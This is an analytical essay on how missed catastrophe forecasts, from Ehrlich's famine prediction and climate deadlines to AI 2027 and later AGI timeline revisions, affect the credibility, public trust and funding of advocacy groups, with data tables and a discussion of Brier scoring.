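### Ehrlich's defence

Ehrlich argued that he had issued his warnings to prevent a disaster. *Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing* (Nater, 2026) repeats this defence on behalf of the campaign group, which Ehrlich co-founded, and adds that nobody could have foreseen how much the Green Revolution would raise harvests. *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009) maintained that the basic message of *The Population Bomb* had become even more important.

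The defence doesn't fit the original forecast. Ehrlich had written that people would starve whatever anyone did, so a successful crash programme would count against him. The Green Revolution also prevented famine mainly by increasing food production, whereas he had called for fewer births. It was somewhat foreseeable too, since Borlaug won his Nobel Prize only two years after the book came out.

A weaker defence, that the alarm helped more people get contraception, is more plausible. Ehrlich's book sold about 2 million copies, according to TIME's *Here's When Americans Really Started to Panic About Overpopulation* (2016), and his group, Zero Population Growth, soon had more than 100 chapters. In 1969 President Nixon told Congress that population growth was one of the most serious challenges of the century. But the birth control pill had been on sale in the United States since 1960, and TIME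 concluded in 1972 that it was unclear how much credit the group deserved for smaller families.

### What happened to the money

Ehrlich's deadline had passed by 1980, but the American government kept increasing its spending on family planning abroad (Lasher, 2015, *50 Years of U.S. International Family Planning Assistance*).

| Fiscal year | US spending on family planning and reproductive health abroad |
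|---|---|
| 1974 | Over $100 million |
| 1981 | Over $200 million |
| 1985 | Over $300 million |
| 1995 | Nearly $580 million |
| 2016 | $607.5 million |

Inflation accounts for much of the early rise, since American prices more than doubled between 1974 and 1985. But real spending didn't peak until 1995, fifteen years after the deadline. It might have grown faster if Ehrlich had been right or had given no date. Lasher attributes the later cuts to the Republicans who won control of Congress in 1994 and opposed the programmes.

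Private money fell later and further. *The Future of Population Funding in the U.S.* (Mazur, 2014) reports that grants American foundations classified as "population" fell from $96 million in 2000 to less than $7 million in 2012. Foundations classify their own grants, and some had only been relabeled, but Mazur found that a substantial amount of money had left the field. Her explanation supports part of the charge that alarm raises money. In the 1960s, she writes, "it was fear of population growth that moved the money." When birth rates fell, several large funders decided that the problem was solved and left.

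*Reflections on the changing nature of the population movement* (Sinding, 2016) is an insider's account of the movement's decline. Sinding, who ran the American government's population programme in the 1980s, blames coercion, the women's rights campaign that grew up against it, and the AIDS crisis, which drew away money and attention. He doesn't list missed predictions among the causes. On funding, Bongaarts and Sinding cite a United Nations estimate that family planning's share of population spending fell from 55% in 1995 to 5% in 2007, although some donors had begun to count family planning under reproductive health.

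Urgency about population growth did harm because some people acted on it. Sinding writes that the movement split over how urgent birth control was. Some of those most worried about population growth thought it too important to leave to individual choice, and some governments used forced sterilisation, cash incentives and quotas. *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) says that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged India's mass sterilisation programmes and China's one-child policy. These abuses provoked the opposition that eventually changed the movement.

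Ehrlich's reputation suffered more than his organisation did. *Zero Population Growth* (Snell, 2003), a student's history paper, reports that membership rose from a few hundred to over 30,000 after the book and was above 50,000 in December 1998. The group renamed itself Population Connection in 2002. Snell attributes the change to the old name's bad associations, whereas the group says the new name better describes its work. In December 2026, nine months after Ehrlich died, *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) attacked a leading scientific journal for calling him a "visionary". Demsas's main complaint was his support for coercive sterilisation, which suggests that his critics now object to more than his missed deadline.

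### From 1.5°C to "12 years"

In October 2018, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a report on limiting warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. It estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the "12 years" slogan to this range. The range ran from 12 to 34 years after 2018, but the slogan used only the earliest date.

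The wording of the deadline changed quickly. On the day of the IPCC report, The Guardian published *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN* (Watts, 2018). The article's opening was narrower than its headline, saying that the world had a dozen years to keep warming to 1.5°C and that risks would worsen beyond that. The newspaper's live coverage, *IPCC climate change report calls for urgent action to phase out fossil fuels* (The Guardian, 2018), at one point gave 12 years to "avoid catastrophic environmental breakdown". Two weeks later, Meat Free Monday, a campaign for eating less meat, used the headline *Twelve years to safeguard the planet* (2018). *The climate emergency* (Hayes, 2021) quotes a later headline with a shorter deadline: "12 years to save the planet? Make that 18 months."

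Myles Allen, a lead author of the IPCC report, objected to the slogan in *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (Allen, 2019). He wrote that the world had warmed by about 1°C and was warming by a little over 0.2°C a decade, which would take it to 1.5°C around 2040. It would get there in 12 years, by 2030, if it had already warmed by 1.2°C and was warming by 0.25°C a decade, figures that were less likely but still within the range of uncertainty. He also denied that disaster would begin at 1.5°C, since harm was already happening and every half a degree mattered.

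Some people took the slogan to mean that the world had 12 years to act. Allen thought this was wrong too. In the scenarios that gave a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C, emissions fell by about half by 2030, so cuts had to begin immediately. Missing that target would make the problem harder, but further cuts would still be worthwhile. Every year without cuts would leave another 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for today's teenagers to remove.

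Allen worried about what those teenagers would think in 2030, when another quarter of a degree of warming would not feel like Armageddon to most of them. Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019) reports a similar argument from Scientific American, that the date made people feel powerless and would give sceptics a way to attack the science. Neither prediction can be tested until 2030. The early end of the IPCC's range now looks more likely. The World Meteorological Organization found that 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, though the threshold refers to an average over a longer period.

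### Climate deadlines that have passed

In 2017 Christiana Figueres, who had led the United Nations' climate negotiations, and her co-authors published an essay in Nature called "Three years to safeguard our climate". It listed targets for 2020, and Legal Planet checked the latest figures in June 2020.

| Target for 2020 | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Renewables supply at least 30% of electricity | 26.4% in 2019 |
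| Electric vehicles make up at least 15% of new car sales | 2.6% in 2019 |
| Cities upgrade at least 3% of buildings a year to near-zero emissions | Under 1.5% in 2019 |
| At least $1 trillion a year goes to climate action | $546 billion in 2018 |

None of the specific targets was on track. Emissions were falling, as the essay had demanded, but the coronavirus was the cause. Legal Planet argues that missed deadlines make supporters despair and give opponents something to use against the movement, but it doesn't measure either effect. The school strikes and Extinction Rebellion, a civil disobedience group, both grew while the world was missing these targets. Few protesters may have known about the targets, and a missed deadline is unlikely to discredit a movement if hardly anyone remembers it.

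Asayama and colleagues accept that the 2030 deadline helped create urgency, but they think it could backfire because governments may look for ways to extend it. A government could let warming pass 1.5°C and promise to lower temperatures later, or reflect sunlight away from the Earth while emissions continue. Declaring an emergency could also excuse authoritarian rule. Because most climate damage will be gradual or intermittent, a predicted catastrophe may not happen on time, and they expect people to become cynical if it doesn't. They argue this without presenting data on whether people have lost trust.

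*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) collects forecasts of climate catastrophe. A summary from their university, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), reports 79 forecasts going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. Of these, 48 had expired by the end of 2020, and all 48 were wrong. This record is less informative than it looks, because if a forecast of the end of civilisation had been correct, nobody would be around to count it. It is still fair to criticise the forecasts for overconfidence, since many included no uncertainty about the date.

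Rode and Fischbeck also found that forecasts mentioning uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than other people did. The public is therefore more likely to hear the overconfident forecasts. This could happen even if every scientist were careful and nobody meant to exaggerate. Rode told Labroots (2021) that repeated failures "can undermine the public's trust in the underlying science". That is plausible, but counting forecasts and their online mentions can't show it. He and Fischbeck recommend making smaller, shorter-term predictions first, so that people can learn how accurate a forecaster is.

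In *Upping the Ante?* (2021), Lauren Feldman and P. Sol Hart gave American adults news about climate change that used the term "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The choice of term had little effect on people's engagement with the issue, although "climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible. News about damage increased fear and reduced hope compared with news about action. The experiment didn't include a missed deadline, so it can't show how trust changes after one.

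### Cancelled shocks and tornado warnings

Asayama and colleagues fear what psychologists call a false-alarm effect, in which people respond less to later warnings after an earlier one didn't come true. Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect in the laboratory and described the results in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He warned volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, cancelled the shock, and then warned them again. Physical signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker after the second warning. But the volunteers could do little about the shock, so this result doesn't show that people would ignore a warning they could act on.

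Tornado warnings provide evidence about how false alarms affect behaviour, because about three-quarters of American warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm rates. Where the local rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. They controlled for other influences on casualties, but areas with many false alarms might still differ in ways they couldn't measure.

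Survey results are less consistent. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people said they took shelter. Most residents thought warnings were more accurate than they are, and their beliefs about false alarms bore no relation to the local record, so they couldn't lose trust over failures they hadn't noticed. But what people say in a survey may differ from what they do in a storm, so these results don't invalidate the casualty figures.

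Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the effect directly in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was wrong more often for some groups than for others. Very high false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, but slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved decisions and made people more willing to follow the advice.

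All this research concerns dangers that people know are real and that return every year. A resident who ignores one tornado warning will soon see whether the next is right. Nobody has seen an AI takeover or a civilisation collapse from overpopulation, so one failed forecast might weaken belief in the danger itself more.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

A successful warning can look just like a false alarm. Many older computers stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 these computers would read "00" as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing this fault, known as Y2K or the millennium bug. Very little went wrong that night, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

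A night without chaos should change someone's mind less if people made repairs. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that the bug is serious. If it is, the chance of visible chaos is 95% without repairs and 10% with them. If it isn't, there will be no chaos either way.

| What people did | Chance the bug was serious, after a quiet night |
|---|---|
| No repairs | 5% |
| Thorough repairs | 47% |

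When thorough repairs follow a warning, the absence of a disaster is almost no evidence against the warning and no evidence for it, so the people who issued it can't simply claim that their work prevented one.

Comparing countries that made different efforts is more informative. Those that prepared much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But they also benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already paid to repair. Some faults were missed and caused harm. In Sheffield, England, a date error produced wrong ages for pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

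### Which missed dates cost most

Ehrlich's forecast was easy to mock because it was precise enough for anyone to check in 1980 whether hundreds of millions of people had starved. Figueres and her co-authors protected themselves with vaguer phrases such as "almost unattainable", but nobody can learn from such a warning how reliable the forecaster is. LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggest that a precise probability can increase trust, so a precise date is probably riskier without a probability than with one.

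Repeated false alarms matter if people notice the repetition. The tornado deaths suggest that many false alarms can make people less careful, while the surveys suggest that people often don't keep count. But others can keep count for them. Legal Planet, for example, listed together Ehrlich's famine prediction, Al Gore's 2006 warning of a point of no return within ten years, and the 12-year slogan. A movement may therefore be judged by the failed predictions of people it has never worked with.

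A failed forecast is easier to remember when it has one prominent source, but that source may also take most of the blame. Ehrlich became the face of the failed famine forecast while American spending on family planning continued to rise. Governments had other advisers and other reasons to pay for contraception. An organisation that depends on one famous forecaster would be less protected if the forecast failed.

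When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, people can credit preventive action instead of concluding that the forecast was wrong, but only if the action was visible and could plausibly have worked. The Y2K engineers could point to the code they had repaired. Ehrlich could also cite the Green Revolution, but he had told readers in 1968 that no such programme would work. Forecasters who hope to prevent a disaster would do better to say beforehand what could stop it and how anyone could tell if it had.

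## Whether near dates serve AI safety groups in the long run

People in AI safety have been arguing about their deadlines before the dates arrive, whereas population and climate campaigners mostly argued about theirs after they had failed. Some of the harshest critics of near dates are afraid of AI and think such dates harm the groups that use them. If they are right, these groups have less to gain from exaggerating than their accusers suppose.

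### Alarm that peaks too soon

In 2023 well-known scientists and company heads began warning in public that AI could cause human extinction, and governments took an interest. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies catastrophic risks, feared that the warnings had been "too successful too soon". He thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, perhaps 20 or 30, but the warnings had often left colleagues outside the field believing it was close.

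He imagined a 2028 in which people had seen AI's benefits and its ordinary harms but nothing close to extinction, and the politicians who had spoken up felt foolish. The most dangerous period might then be only beginning, just as leaders became harder to persuade. He advised campaigners to say plainly that nobody knew the date and that it could well be more than a decade off. He also wanted them to befriend researchers who study AI's present harms, since they were likely to look right in five years.

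One reader replied that even if transformative AI took 20 or 30 years, AI would be doing impressive things by 2033 and people would expect more, so few would accuse the campaigners of raising a false alarm. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument. Another reader instead expected people to blame the campaigners for slowing down something wonderful, because a technology that people use every day without coming to harm looks safe.

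The first serious loss of standing for AI safety groups came in Washington, sooner than either reader expected and for a different reason. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 after enormous promotion, mostly its own, and many users were disappointed. Garrison Lovely's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* (2025), written for MIT Technology Review, quotes two White House advisers. Sacks said that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", and Sriram Krishnan said that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". But 2027, the year in AI 2027's title, was still more than a year away. *GPT-5*, an essay on the launch, argued that the model's stronger versions were clearly the best of their kind and that a botched release had misled people.

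### The year in a title

AI 2027 has the best-known date in the field, and one of the field's founders disliked it from the start. In an online comment, Yudkowsky wrote that the title was "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". He thought it bought short-term gains at the expense of "more cooperative actors". (The comment appears to be his, since the person he was answering had just brought up his bet with "Bryan", evidently the economist Bryan Caplan.)

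Kokotajlo answered that his team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected before publication. The team had held a survey to choose the title. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". In hindsight, he thought only the third would have been better than the title they used.

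Others defended the title. One commenter thought no alternative would have attracted as much attention. Another said that people who believe AGI is that close should say so loudly, partly so that everyone can see if they turn out to be wrong. A third thought the year hardly mattered, because nobody would criticize the title if AI had clearly stopped being a normal technology by the end of 2027, and choosing "AI 2029" instead wouldn't have prevented criticism if it hadn't.

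That last argument is persuasive about the general public, who will judge by how strange the world looks, but less so about opponents, who can point out that the year in the title has passed. Yudkowsky's phrase about cooperative actors also suggests that groups that never named a year may share the embarrassment of a missed date.

### Arguing without a date

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, wants advocates to talk much less about timelines. She thinks AI has for years been dangerous enough to justify a pause, and that campaigning for one makes sense whether AGI is two years away or fifteen. She argues that plans are too fragile if each new forecast changes them. She has seen people drop projects that might have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse.

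She also thinks dates are a poor way to persuade outsiders, because they frighten newcomers without making clear what they should do, and lead people to argue about the forecast instead of the danger. This fits her group's 2024 appeal, which included no forecast.

Someone who values forecasting work replied that most people whose decisions matter, including those in government, have not spent years reading about AI. A careful forecast has sometimes persuaded them to take AGI seriously when they had many other problems to deal with. A specific forecast can also calm people, because the dates in published models are sometimes later than those discussed at AI companies and Bay Area parties.

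Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the 20 people Lovely interviewed, said that the case for worrying "isn't about imminence". Toner similarly said that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, a lot of people should already be working on it.

The argument that superintelligence would be hard to control has never depended on a date. A sceptic might call this position a retreat, since most of Lovely's interviewees had moved their own dates slightly later over the previous year. Asking people to give this year rather than next, or to leave a degree unfinished, does depend on a date, so a group that says the danger isn't about imminence can't also use imminence to hurry its donors.

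### A search for false alarms

Around the start of 2025, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes about AI safety, tried to find out whether its advocates had already raised false alarms. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose had said that people were discounting the warnings because new systems kept coming out without ending the world. She asked on Twitter for a specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and nobody sent one that met her standard.

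Her search was small, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the post and most of her followers shared her views. She did find some embarrassments, mostly proposals for strict rules on AI systems that turned out to be harmless. A 2023 report from The Future Society, a nonprofit, classed any model trained with more than 10²³ calculations as one that could threaten humanity if seriously misaligned, though Meta had already released a model above that threshold. Hastings-Woodhouse fairly distinguishes a proposal like this from a prediction, but a politician who remembers the proposal may not make the same distinction.

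People who avoid making checkable predictions would also have no failed ones on record. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges this in Yudkowsky's case, saying his refusal to give dates is either to his credit or an enormous cop-out, depending on one's view. Hinton did give a range of 5 to 20 years in 2023, so on her reading nobody can fairly accuse him of a false alarm until 2043.

She wrote that if AI able to disempower humanity has not appeared within ten years at most, it will be fair to say that her own field cried wolf. She urged forecasters to stress their uncertainty. One reader objected that governments don't act urgently on hedged statements, and that only technical experts would think less of a campaigner for sounding too sure. The examples of Sacks and Krishnan don't support that last claim.

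### Warnings that will probably be wrong

A group can reasonably warn of an early date that it thinks unlikely. If acting early does nine times as much good when the date is right as it wastes when the date is wrong, acting is worthwhile at any probability above 10%. A reader commenting on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a late-2025 post that accused the field of repeatedly postponing its dates, similarly argued that a 10% chance of transformative AI within the decade justified the effort going into AI safety, even if most experts doubted that current methods would lead to AGI.

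Another reader answered that money spent on AI could have gone to nuclear disarmament, which might do more good if AI comes late. A third added that a successful pause could hold back medicine and economic growth if the paused AI would have been harmless. Both objections raise the probability at which action becomes worthwhile, but not to 50%.

An honest warning of this kind puts the group's reputation at risk because the event it describes usually doesn't happen. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes one from November 2026. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gave a "maybe 20%" chance that AI acting outside its developers' intentions would disrupt ordinary life within a year, through deaths, enslavement or a major war. If his estimate is right, there is an 80% chance that this won't have happened by November 2027. If three people each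 gave an accurate 20% warning about independent events, there would be a 51% chance that none of the events happened.

Some of the audience will remember only that Shlegeris said they might be dead. Wennerberg has nearly the opposite complaint, that Shlegeris buried the threat under "dry qualifiers". A forecaster can't satisfy both kinds of listener, but people in the road-salting experiment trusted forecasts more when they came with probabilities, so it is probably better to include them.

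### Investors hear the forecast too

A published forecast can reach investors as well as the donors a fundraising appeal is meant for. One commenter worried that an investor who came to believe AGI was near but did not fear it would "rush to invest briefcases full of cash into the AI race", which would bring AGI sooner and make it more dangerous.

A researcher who had published a paper on timelines replied that he had worried about this beforehand but hadn't seen it happen. The venture capitalists who contacted him mostly wanted to back small companies that build products on existing models, because few of their funds were large enough to invest in the leading AI companies. He saw no jump in Nvidia's share price when the paper came out. This is weak evidence, as he more or less said himself, because the largest investors wouldn't have needed to write to him.

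Outside critics argue more broadly that activists who wanted to slow AI down have only sped it up. Landau-Taylor (2025) makes this case in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus writes that warnings of imminent AGI gave the AI companies free publicity, and that they carried extra weight because the people issuing them seemed independent. He thinks the warnings also helped convince the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. He partly blames the warnings for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's aggressive treatment of Anthropic, which had resisted the use of its AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous drones.

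Marcus is guessing at Hegseth's motives, and says so. The AI companies were also predicting AGI, to much larger audiences, and Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year. Investors who could see those sales had little need for a charity's forecast. Marcus's argument is more plausible for 2023, when there was less revenue. Even then, it holds only if the charities added something to what the executives were already saying.

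His charge still matters by the groups' own standards. If predicting a near date for AGI brings a safety group $1 million but also moves $100 million towards building AGI faster, the prediction has done the group's cause more harm than good, whatever happens to its reputation.

### What a near date is worth to a cynic and to a believer

Suppose a group names a near date and raises an extra $2 million a year for the five years before it, or $10 million in total. If the date passes without AGI, donors trust the group less, and it loses $2 million a year in donations for the next 15 years, or $30 million in total. If AGI arrives by the date, the group no longer needs the money. These amounts are invented, since nobody has measured either effect.

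A cynic who privately gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by then has an expected loss of 95% of $30 million, or $28.5 million, which is far more than the gain. The cynic also expects a longer period of embarrassment after the date passes. A sincere believer who gives it a 70% chance has an expected loss of only $9 million, which is less than the gain. With these figures, naming the date is worthwhile only for someone who thinks AGI is at least two-thirds likely by then.

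The cynic's sums change if somebody else bears the loss, or if nobody notices the failure.

| The cynic's situation | Gain | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with the group for all 20 years | $10 million | $28.5 million | Loses $18.5 million |
| Leaves two years after the date | $10 million | $3.8 million | Gains $6.2 million |
| Makes a claim so vague that the penalty is only a quarter as large | $10 million | $7.1 million | Gains $2.9 million |
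| Has donors who forget after three years | $10 million | $5.7 million | Gains $4.3 million |
| Shares the loss equally with nine other groups | $10 million | $2.9 million | Gains $7.1 million |

The second row fits a hired fundraiser better than a founder. Yudkowsky has been warning about AI for more than two decades, and Kokotajlo's career rests on forecasts published under his own name, so neither could easily distance himself from a failed forecast. Vague wording is safer for the group but may raise less, and in this example it is the worse choice if it raises less than $7.1 million. Donors may well forget a missed date, judging by how few people keep track of false tornado warnings, but Sacks and others have good reason to remind them.

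The temptation to name a false date is strongest when the groups share the loss. One group that does so comes out $7.1 million ahead, because the other nine bear most of the damage. But if all ten do it and the damage adds up, each gains $10 million and loses $28.5 million. They would all be better off if none had named a date, yet each would still be tempted to. Yudkowsky described the same problem when he complained about the AI 2027 title, though he was writing about people who believed their forecast.

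A group can also lose money by naming a near date that its staff sincerely believe in. Suppose naming the date raises $10 million but loses the group $30 million if AGI hasn't arrived by then. Staff who have talked one another into a 70% chance of AGI by the date will expect the group to end up $1 million better off. If the evidence supports only a 30% chance, the group will on average end up $11 million worse off. Because a missed date can hurt the group this much, deliberate deceit is an unlikely explanation for precise, signed forecasts, though it is more plausible for vague appeals written by people who will have left before the date passes.

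### Trust and money after the doubts of 2025

The months after GPT-5's release are the closest thing so far to a test. Forecast dates moved later, talk of an AI bubble spread, and hostile officials declared victory. If donors punish groups for bad news about timelines, giving should have fallen.

Funding for AI safety seems to have risen. In its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which has estimates for most of the field's main funders, Manifund expects Coefficient Giving, the largest, to give about 2.4 times as much in 2026 as in 2025, and several others to give much more as well.

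| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million |

Some of this money is counted twice because funders give through one another. The increase is also weak evidence of trust in the groups that named dates. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn's share of the main 2026 round was $34.1 million, about what the whole fund gave in 2025. Nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz, who joined as a second funder. The Long-Term Future Fund announced in August that it was closing, but its successor expects to give more than three times as much as it did.

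The doubts were also short-lived. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had moved their forecasts earlier again (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), so funders made many of the year's decisions after the mood had changed. MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser is a better test, because the doubts were still fresh then. It missed its target but was still the strongest in MIRI's history.

Public worry about AI didn't fall either. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 50% a year earlier, a change small enough to be chance. Gallup (2026) found a clearer rise, from 31% to 39%, in the share who think AI does more harm than good. Neither question was about AI safety groups, and people may have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills. Jain's (2026) *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*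 reports a poll of 3,008 voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues.

Warnings have since reached far more people. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his post had more than 100 million views within days. A similar resignation in February, when many people still doubted that AGI was near, got about 1 million views in 48 hours. Senators as politically far apart as Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders took up the subject.

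Lichtenberg suggests that this may have had causes other than trust being lost and then regained. Most Americans had turned against new data centres between the two resignations, and posts can spread because they are already spreading. View counts also measure attention rather than belief. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, attacked Coxon's claim that humanity might be gone in five years. The audience at a book talk that autumn laughed when Wennerberg asked why campaigners against data centres and campaigners against extinction had so little to do with each other.

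During the downbeat months, people had come to expect that a major forecast would fail, but none had. By November 2026 early dates were back in the headlines. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) quotes one forecast that superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. If nobody deliberately slows development and 2027 ends without such a system, a prominent near date will have plainly failed, and donors will be able to judge it.

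## How to hold hedged and revised forecasts to account

AI 2027 has a year in its title, but when it came out in April 2025, none of its authors had a median forecast for AGI that early. If 2027 ends without AGI, they can truthfully say they thought this more likely than not, and if AGI arrives by then, they can point to the title. They have also changed their dates several times since. Careful forecasters give odds and change them when the evidence changes, so neither habit is dishonest. But someone who exaggerates can use the same habits to avoid ever being proved wrong, so donors need a way to tell the two apart.

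### Why the authors kept 2027

Kokotajlo had given even odds of AGI by 2027 since December 2022, so 2027 was his median when his team began the first draft in January 2024. By the time they published, his median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more readable, said they kept 2027 because it was still the single year Kokotajlo thought most likely and because it would be "annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that he thought events would probably move more slowly.

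After a reader called it a little disingenuous to set the scenario in the most likely year, Lifland explained the choice more fully in a comment on Ord's essay about broad timelines. Kokotajlo led the project, and the scenario was supposed to represent his view, because giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee. Moving a nearly finished draft to 2028 would have taken a lot of work. Lifland could have pushed for a date between his own and Kokotajlo's, but he didn't really consider it because 2027 seemed plausible enough. He thinks the most likely year is a fair choice if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about it.

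He also said that he probably gave some weight to telling people that things could get strange very soon, though he wasn't sure this had affected the decision. How well the story would spread wasn't an explicit consideration. This gives critics a little support, since at least one author saw a benefit in an early date besides accuracy. But Kokotajlo had held the date for more than a year before there was a scenario to promote. In February 2024 he wrote that he expected to need his money within about three years, because he put a 50% chance on AGI by then. He was planning his own finances around the date, so he probably believed it.

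A detailed story can also have an earlier date than its author's forecast even if the author has no wish to alarm people. One commenter said that someone planning a project might list the steps and get a total of four months, but would tell a colleague to expect six because something unexpected usually causes a delay. Lifland described a pressure in the other direction in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the likeliest outcome will never include it. Yet the chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%. A scenario built from likely steps can therefore be unlikely overall, and its date is a poor summary of what its authors expect.

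*AI 2027* could have explained more clearly that 2027 was a modal year rather than a median. Its website called the scenario "our best guess about what that might look like", while Alexander was telling his blog's readers that it was faster than he expected. On 22 November 2025, nearly eight months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note near the top saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Alexander's readers had known this from the start, but many people who saw only the title had not.

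### Reports of a delayed apocalypse

In January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that he now expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s, instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034. Further down, the article acknowledged that the new forecast didn't include a date for humanity's destruction. It also mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and quoted Kokotajlo as saying that his team's timelines had been longer than 2027 all along.

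The AI Futures Project replied later that month to similar stories in The Guardian, The Independent and other papers. It objected that reporters had compared an old mode with a new median and had attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo. The project's website had shown a forecast based on Lifland's assumptions by default, with a label next to the graph identifying them as his. The group still changed the default to Kokotajlo's assumptions. Lifland told AXRP that this would cause less confusion because Kokotajlo is better known.

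Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and his median for automated coding was late 2029, not the early 2030s. The newspapers were right that his forecast had become later, but they exaggerated the change. The authors were partly responsible, and admitted that they hadn't reported their old medians or new mode "very prominently". A group that wants to be judged by its median should put it where reporters will easily see it.

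### What moved, and by how much

The group forecasts several milestones, and readers can easily mistake a switch between them for a revised forecast. An automated coder is AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher could also replace the company's researchers. AGI here means AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The table gives medians, except in the last column.

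| Milestone and forecaster | April 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About mid-2029 | – | 35–65% chance before 2028 (all authors) |
| AGI, Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About mid-2033 | – | As above |
| Automated coder, Kokotajlo | – | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | – |
| Automated coder, Lifland | – | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | – |
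| Automated coder, Halstead | – | – | – | January 2029 | – |
| Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo | – | – | – | About the end of 2028 | Likely in 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, other authors | – | – | – | Later than Kokotajlo's | Likely in 2027 |

In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030. In January 2026, his median for an automated coder, which is an easier milestone, was early 2032. His expectations had therefore moved later by more than the roughly two years between those dates.

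For their August dates, Lifland and colleagues also assumed that no government slows AI down. They admitted that they hadn't been clear about this before, and that only some of them had been assuming it. Some of the shift between April and August may therefore come from a change in the question, though the group announced and explained the change.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how far a probability was from what happened. It is the square of the difference between the probability, written as a decimal, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1.

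| Forecast | Score if the event doesn't happen | Score if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| "Plausible" | None | None |

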